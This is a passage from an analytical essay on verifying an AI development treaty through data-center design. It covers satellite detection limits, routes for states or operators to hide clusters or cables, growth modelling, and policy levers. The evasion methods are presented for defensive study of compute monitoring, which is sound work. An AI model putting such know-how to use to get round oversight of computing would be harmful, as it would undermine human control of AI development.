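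Technical progress makes cheating easier. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training, which splits one training run across several locations, to let many data centers act as one. They give the example of a site with 5,000 chips that could take part in such a run. With H100s, it would draw a little over 6 megawatts, less than the roughly 10 megawatts at which satellites reliably detect a data center. Four such sites would have about as many chips as a single 25-megawatt cluster. Scher and Thiergart conclude that a treaty may have to cover even fairly small data centers. Inspectors would then have to check many buildings that were not designed for inspection.

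If only new data centers are ready for inspection, cheaters could also move to an older declared one nearby, which may be the easiest place to hide an undeclared cluster.

### What satellites can add

Satellite images are most useful for checking sites the verifier already knows about. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists what is visible at 50-centimeter resolution: data halls, substations, rows of backup generators, cooling towers, and month-to-month construction progress. It compares images of two sites, Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with the owners' public statements and finds inconsistencies at both. A verifier could check an operator's declared construction dates in the same way. After a baseline inspection, new images could also show an extra generator or an extension that the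 operator had not mentioned.

Satellite images can't show chips or anything else indoors. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, substations in hot countries often are too, and the cables between a substation and a data hall may run underground. The Federation of American Scientists concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because smaller data centers may occupy existing buildings and lack the usual outdoor equipment. A large building with only trucks around it is probably a warehouse, but a state hiding a cluster would want the building to look like a warehouse.

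Searching a whole country by satellite also costs much more than checking a known site. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometer. At that price, an image of the 875-acre Stargate Abilene campus costs a little over $50, while one pass over the roughly 9.5 million square kilometers of a country the size of China or the United States costs more than $140 million. Great powers have their own satellites and would not pay those prices, but analysts would still have to go through the images.

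At Fordow, the images mainly helped establish when construction took place. Details of the plant's design came from governments that shared them with the IAEA. A verifier looking for a secret data center would probably need similar tips to know which warehouse to look at.

### Which kinds of cheating become harder

Early design probably helps most against unrecorded cables. Inspectors can see every trench for a few weeks and may never see it again, and a cable that bypasses the network taps could undermine the rest of the monitoring. The benefit is smaller for hidden rooms, because their racks need power and cooling that inspectors can trace later, at least outside the largest campuses. It is smaller still for undeclared power supplies, since meters can reveal most of them. All of these gains require enough inspectors on site during construction, with authority to stop work. If nobody observed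 the construction, a building with the right conduits and rooms would still be cheaper to monitor, but it could conceal a great deal.

Early design leaves the risk of secret data centers about the same, or raises it if cheating moves there. It also does little about a state that stops cooperating after the drawings are complete, or about an operator who runs forbidden work on declared chips. The taps and the audit room are meant to detect that forbidden work.

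There is no known measurement of how much early design reduces any of these risks. Baker and colleagues give no detection rate for construction inspections, and no verification-ready data center exists to compare with an ordinary one. The benefit is therefore open to dispute, and Daley expects domestic opponents of a treaty to use any remaining doubt to demand more assurance.

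## Whether new buildings would come in time, and who could require them

A prepared building is useful to a verifier only if it is open by the time a treaty takes effect. Suppose every operator starts designing for verification today, and the first of these buildings opens after L years. Anything that opens sooner comes from older plans. If the world's AI computing capacity doubles every T years, and the older buildings keep whatever computing they hold at year L, their share of the total halves every T years after that. The share at year t in buildings designed from now on is therefore

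share(t) = 1 − 2^(−(t − L)/T)

for t above L, and zero before then. With T = 1 and L = 2, the share is zero at year 2, 50 percent at year 3 and 75 percent at year 4.

### Growth and construction times

Capacity is currently growing faster than that. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing about sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the installed total will eventually grow at that rate too, which makes T about 0.75. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the total grew even faster in 2025, tripling to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, counting every chip sold.

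L varies more from site to site. Large campuses can take under two years, but GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or permits show that crews are clearing land, so its count excludes the months architects spend drawing beforehand. A project that takes two years from first drawing to first operation is therefore fast.

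The table applies these values and two less favorable cases.

| Assumptions | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current growth, buildings open after 1.5 years | 37% | 75% | 90% | 96% |
| Current growth, 2 years | 0% | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| Current growth, 3.6 years | 0% | 0% | 31% | 73% |
| Current growth, 2 years, and older halls always get the newest chips | 0% | 47% | 72% | 85% |
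| No growth in yearly additions, 2 years | 0% | 22% | 36% | 46% |

The first three rows probably overstate the case for early design, because growth at this pace would soon become extremely expensive. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so adding 2.5 times as much computing as the year before would take nearly twice as much money. Spending is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and four more years of near-doubling would take it to almost $14 trillion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 forecast that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so further growth would depend more on borrowing or outside investors.

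The last row shows what happens if additions stop growing. Because the total tripled in 2025, that year's additions made up two-thirds of it. If operators keep adding two-thirds of today's total every year, the share becomes

share(t) = (2/3)(t − L) / (1 + (2/3)t)

which is only 36 percent at year 4. Construction delays would hurt too. Archdesk, a construction software company, cites an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30 to 50 percent of the capacity due in 2026 will slip to 2027 or later.

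Putting new chips in old halls also reduces the share. OpenAI's computing grew about fourfold a year through 2025 while the power capacity of its data centers tripled, so each megawatt supported about a third more computing every year. If operators always put the newest chips in their older halls, those halls would do as much computing per megawatt as new ones. The share would then depend on how fast power capacity grows, which at these rates doubles about every 13 months instead of every nine.

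Refitting every hall that often is unrealistic. In *A Data Center Has 4 Core Systems*, Saxena (2026) reports Meta's Manish Kadakia's account of how new chips are changing servers, networks, power and cooling, so a refit can involve much more than swapping racks. But suppliers are trying to make refits easier. In *NVIDIA outlines 800 VDC power plan for AI factories*, Tarre (2026) describes designs that would move existing sites to 800-volt direct current in stages, which could let operators add denser racks without rebuilding. Old buildings will matter for longer if these designs work well.

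Even if new designs made up a high share of capacity, a lot of retrofitting would remain. At current growth, the world's capacity will reach more than six times today's level in the two years before the first building designed now opens, and all of it will be in buildings from older plans. When new designs reach 84 percent of the total, the remaining 16 percent will still be six times today's capacity.

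The calculation also assumes that every builder takes part immediately. The 84 percent at year 4 falls to 42 percent if only half of them take part, and to 60 percent if they all start a year late.

### If the deadline is 2027

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI, predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They define this as roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

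The forecasters' main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI caused most of the acceleration. Their own model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect this large by November. Their simpler methods give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They published quickly because of the urgency and warn that the modeling may contain errors, though they think any errors are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

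The share is zero in every row of the table for mid-2028, which is about a year and a half away. If governments signed a treaty because of such systems, verifiers would have to start in existing buildings. New buildings would not contribute to the first inspections, but preparing them could still help a little, since a building designed today would be under construction in 2027 and might open without needing a retrofit.

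Retrofits might not be ready by then either. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged in July 2025 that verifying rules on data centers was possible within a few years, given serious effort. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), December 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concluded that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down until verification tools allowed them to restart. In that case, the equipment would be the first priority, because a prepared building would save its owner expensive days of shutdown only once there was equipment to install.

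At current growth, new designs reach half of all capacity after L + T years, or about September 2029 if L is 2 years and T is 0.75. If yearly additions stay flat instead, it takes 5.5 years, until mid-2032. Someone who expects a treaty in 2028 should therefore put almost all their effort into retrofits, but someone who expects one in the mid-2030s has good reason to change the designs of new data centers now.

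### Plan A

The same group, AI Futures Project, assumes more time in its July 2026 proposal, *AI 2040*. In the proposal's Plan A scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and then delay superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends this plan but does not expect events to follow it. It says smarter-than-human AI will probably arrive within one to ten years, and it chose 2029 because a scenario needs dates.

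Under the deal, companies would make their AI research public, and governments would monitor nearly all AI computing. Each country could also destroy the other's computing capacity if the deal broke down, but it would lose its own too. *AI 2040* calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, a brief secondhand summary, reports that the plan would track 98.5 percent of chips through audited "whitesites". The plan allows one to two years to develop verification technology that works without trust, and assumes that untrackable computing won't become feasible for about ten years. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the untracked 1.5 percent would be 300,000, about as many as Epoch AI attributes to all of Colossus 1.

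Much of the monitoring could begin in existing buildings. The plan would have most chips run inference, and optical taps would let governments read the traffic. It would also remove the backend network, which inference can largely do without but ordinary large-scale training can't. Crews can disconnect cables in an old hall as easily as in a new one. Suppose each rack could then send only 10 megabytes a second over the frontend network. One update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours to leave the rack. (Methods that compress updates or send them less often would weaken this limit.)

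Plan A also expects far more computing than exists now. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, notes that the plan caps inference without privacy guarantees at 100 billion H100-equivalents, 5,000 times the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. Nearly all of the chips allowed under that cap would be in buildings nobody has designed yet. The plan therefore depends on retrofits at the start and on new buildings later.

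The paper's schedule doesn't settle when designers should begin. If they start now, prepared buildings could hold 60 percent of capacity by late 2029. If they wait until a treaty is signed, the first prepared buildings would open around 2031. The verification technology would be ready at about the same time if its development took the full two years. In that case waiting would do less harm than it first appears, but every data center that opened in the meantime would need a retrofit.

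The essay's main criticism is that Plan A has no procedure for deciding what to ban. In one episode, the two countries disagree about a Chinese company's work on AI that keeps learning after release, and the American and Chinese presidents bargain, threaten and yell until China gives in. According to the essay, governments probably wouldn't put their economies at each other's mercy on those terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the status quo and invited better proposals. He may be right, but a loosely structured deal gives an architect little to work from.

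Another objection in the essay is that China probably wouldn't think it needed such a deal, since the American lead is only about eight months. Kokotajlo conceded that if China caught up, it would have less reason to sign, though the United States might then have more. A third objection is that governments could use the taps for surveillance and drop the privacy protections later. A building with convenient places for taps would make that easier, so designers would need to consider who controls those places if the treaty ends.

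*What Plan A Cannot Verify* calls the plan the best blueprint anyone has published but argues that its weakest link is conduct rather than technology. Other critics would rather limit the supply of computing than build so much more of it. One of them, in a discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, guessed that heavy restrictions could gain 15 to 30 years. Under such a policy, few new data centers would open, and verifiers would need retrofits almost everywhere.

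### Requiring it without a treaty

Governments that want prepared buildings by 2029 would need to influence builders before there is a treaty to enforce. They would have fairly few builders to reach. Epoch AI's database covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing, and Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's total at the end of 2025.

A government can set conditions on what it buys. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, reports that the US Department of Energy plans to build nine supercomputers with technology companies at three national laboratories. One, Solstice at Argonne, will have 100,000 Nvidia chips. The department could include spare conduits and accessible power cables in its specifications, and Argonne would be a reasonable place to test them. Los Alamos would be a poor place to invite Chinese inspectors because it designs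 nuclear weapons. China could set similar conditions for computers it buys, but purchases like these cover little of either country's commercial computing capacity.

Governments could also use leases of public land to set requirements for private data centers. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) assessed 17 Department of Energy sites and found moderate potential at most of them. Two of the highest-ranked were Pantex in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear warheads, and the Kansas City National Security Campus, which makes parts for them. A lease could easily require a suitable floor plan, but the US government would probably refuse foreign inspectors at these two sites. China's government owns the country's urban land, so it could impose similar terms.

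Faster permits are probably the most persuasive offer a government could make to builders, given what Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate a delay costs. The White House's *AI Assessment* (2025), which accompanied an executive order by President Biden, treated power and permitting as obstacles to American leadership in AI. The Institute for Progress's *Special Compute Zones* proposes zones where companies could build multi-gigawatt clusters faster. A zone could offer quick approval in return for verification-ready construction, as long as checking the drawings didn't use up the time saved.

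Local governments can still refuse new data centers. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that Lordstown, Ohio, where one Stargate site is located, has banned future data centers. Suspicion of foreign inspectors could add to local opposition, as suspicion of Washington did at Mayak.

Beijing has more direct control over construction. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) describes a draft plan in which 80 percent of the chips would be domestic. If Beijing can specify the chips, it can also specify where the cables enter. It would probably want the United States to do the same, and the exchange could be lopsided. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger data center, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest.

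The US could use export licenses to set requirements for foreign data centers that buy American chips. It has already considered new conditions on computing abroad, including a rule to limit China's remote access to chips, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*. A license could require the buyer to limit cable entrances, keep a record of every chip and let an inspector check both. The host country might accept these terms, especially if the data center made it a target. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that such sites may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival.

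China is unlikely to copy a condition it sees as part of an effort to contain it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, says American controls could move toward either a transactional approach to China or strict enforcement, but that a middle path is more likely. Matching rules for data centers could be part of a transaction, but under strict enforcement they would look like another American demand. Licenses also don't cover data centers inside the United States.

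Security standards could apply to new data centers. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes that the 2025 AI Action Plan declared data center construction a national security imperative, and that more than $500 billion has gone into new AI data centers. A standard for protecting that investment could require few entrances, complete cable records and separate halls, all of which would also help a verifier. Companies would have their own reasons to comply. Even without an agreement, China might well adopt similar rules to keep out American spies. But as with Security Level 5, a strict standard might forbid some of the equipment that inspectors would later need.

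Voluntary commitments are the quickest option, and American companies have recently been willing to discuss them. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports on secret safety measures that the administration was developing with companies in August 2026. The companies were pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts, and lawmakers criticized the approach as ad hoc. A company could add a few conduits to such a commitment without waiting for legislation, but it could drop them just as quickly if they delayed a project.

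Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a method that needs no construction. Each company would log the chip-hours used by every job and publish the totals by type of work. In their example, research to make models more capable falls from 66 percent of computing to 20 percent. They admit that the basic version could not reliably verify a slowdown, but they think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. Rival governments could publish the same kind of figures, and a shared format would help later inspectors. Until then, China would have to take the American figures largely on trust, and it can't match measures kept secret from it.
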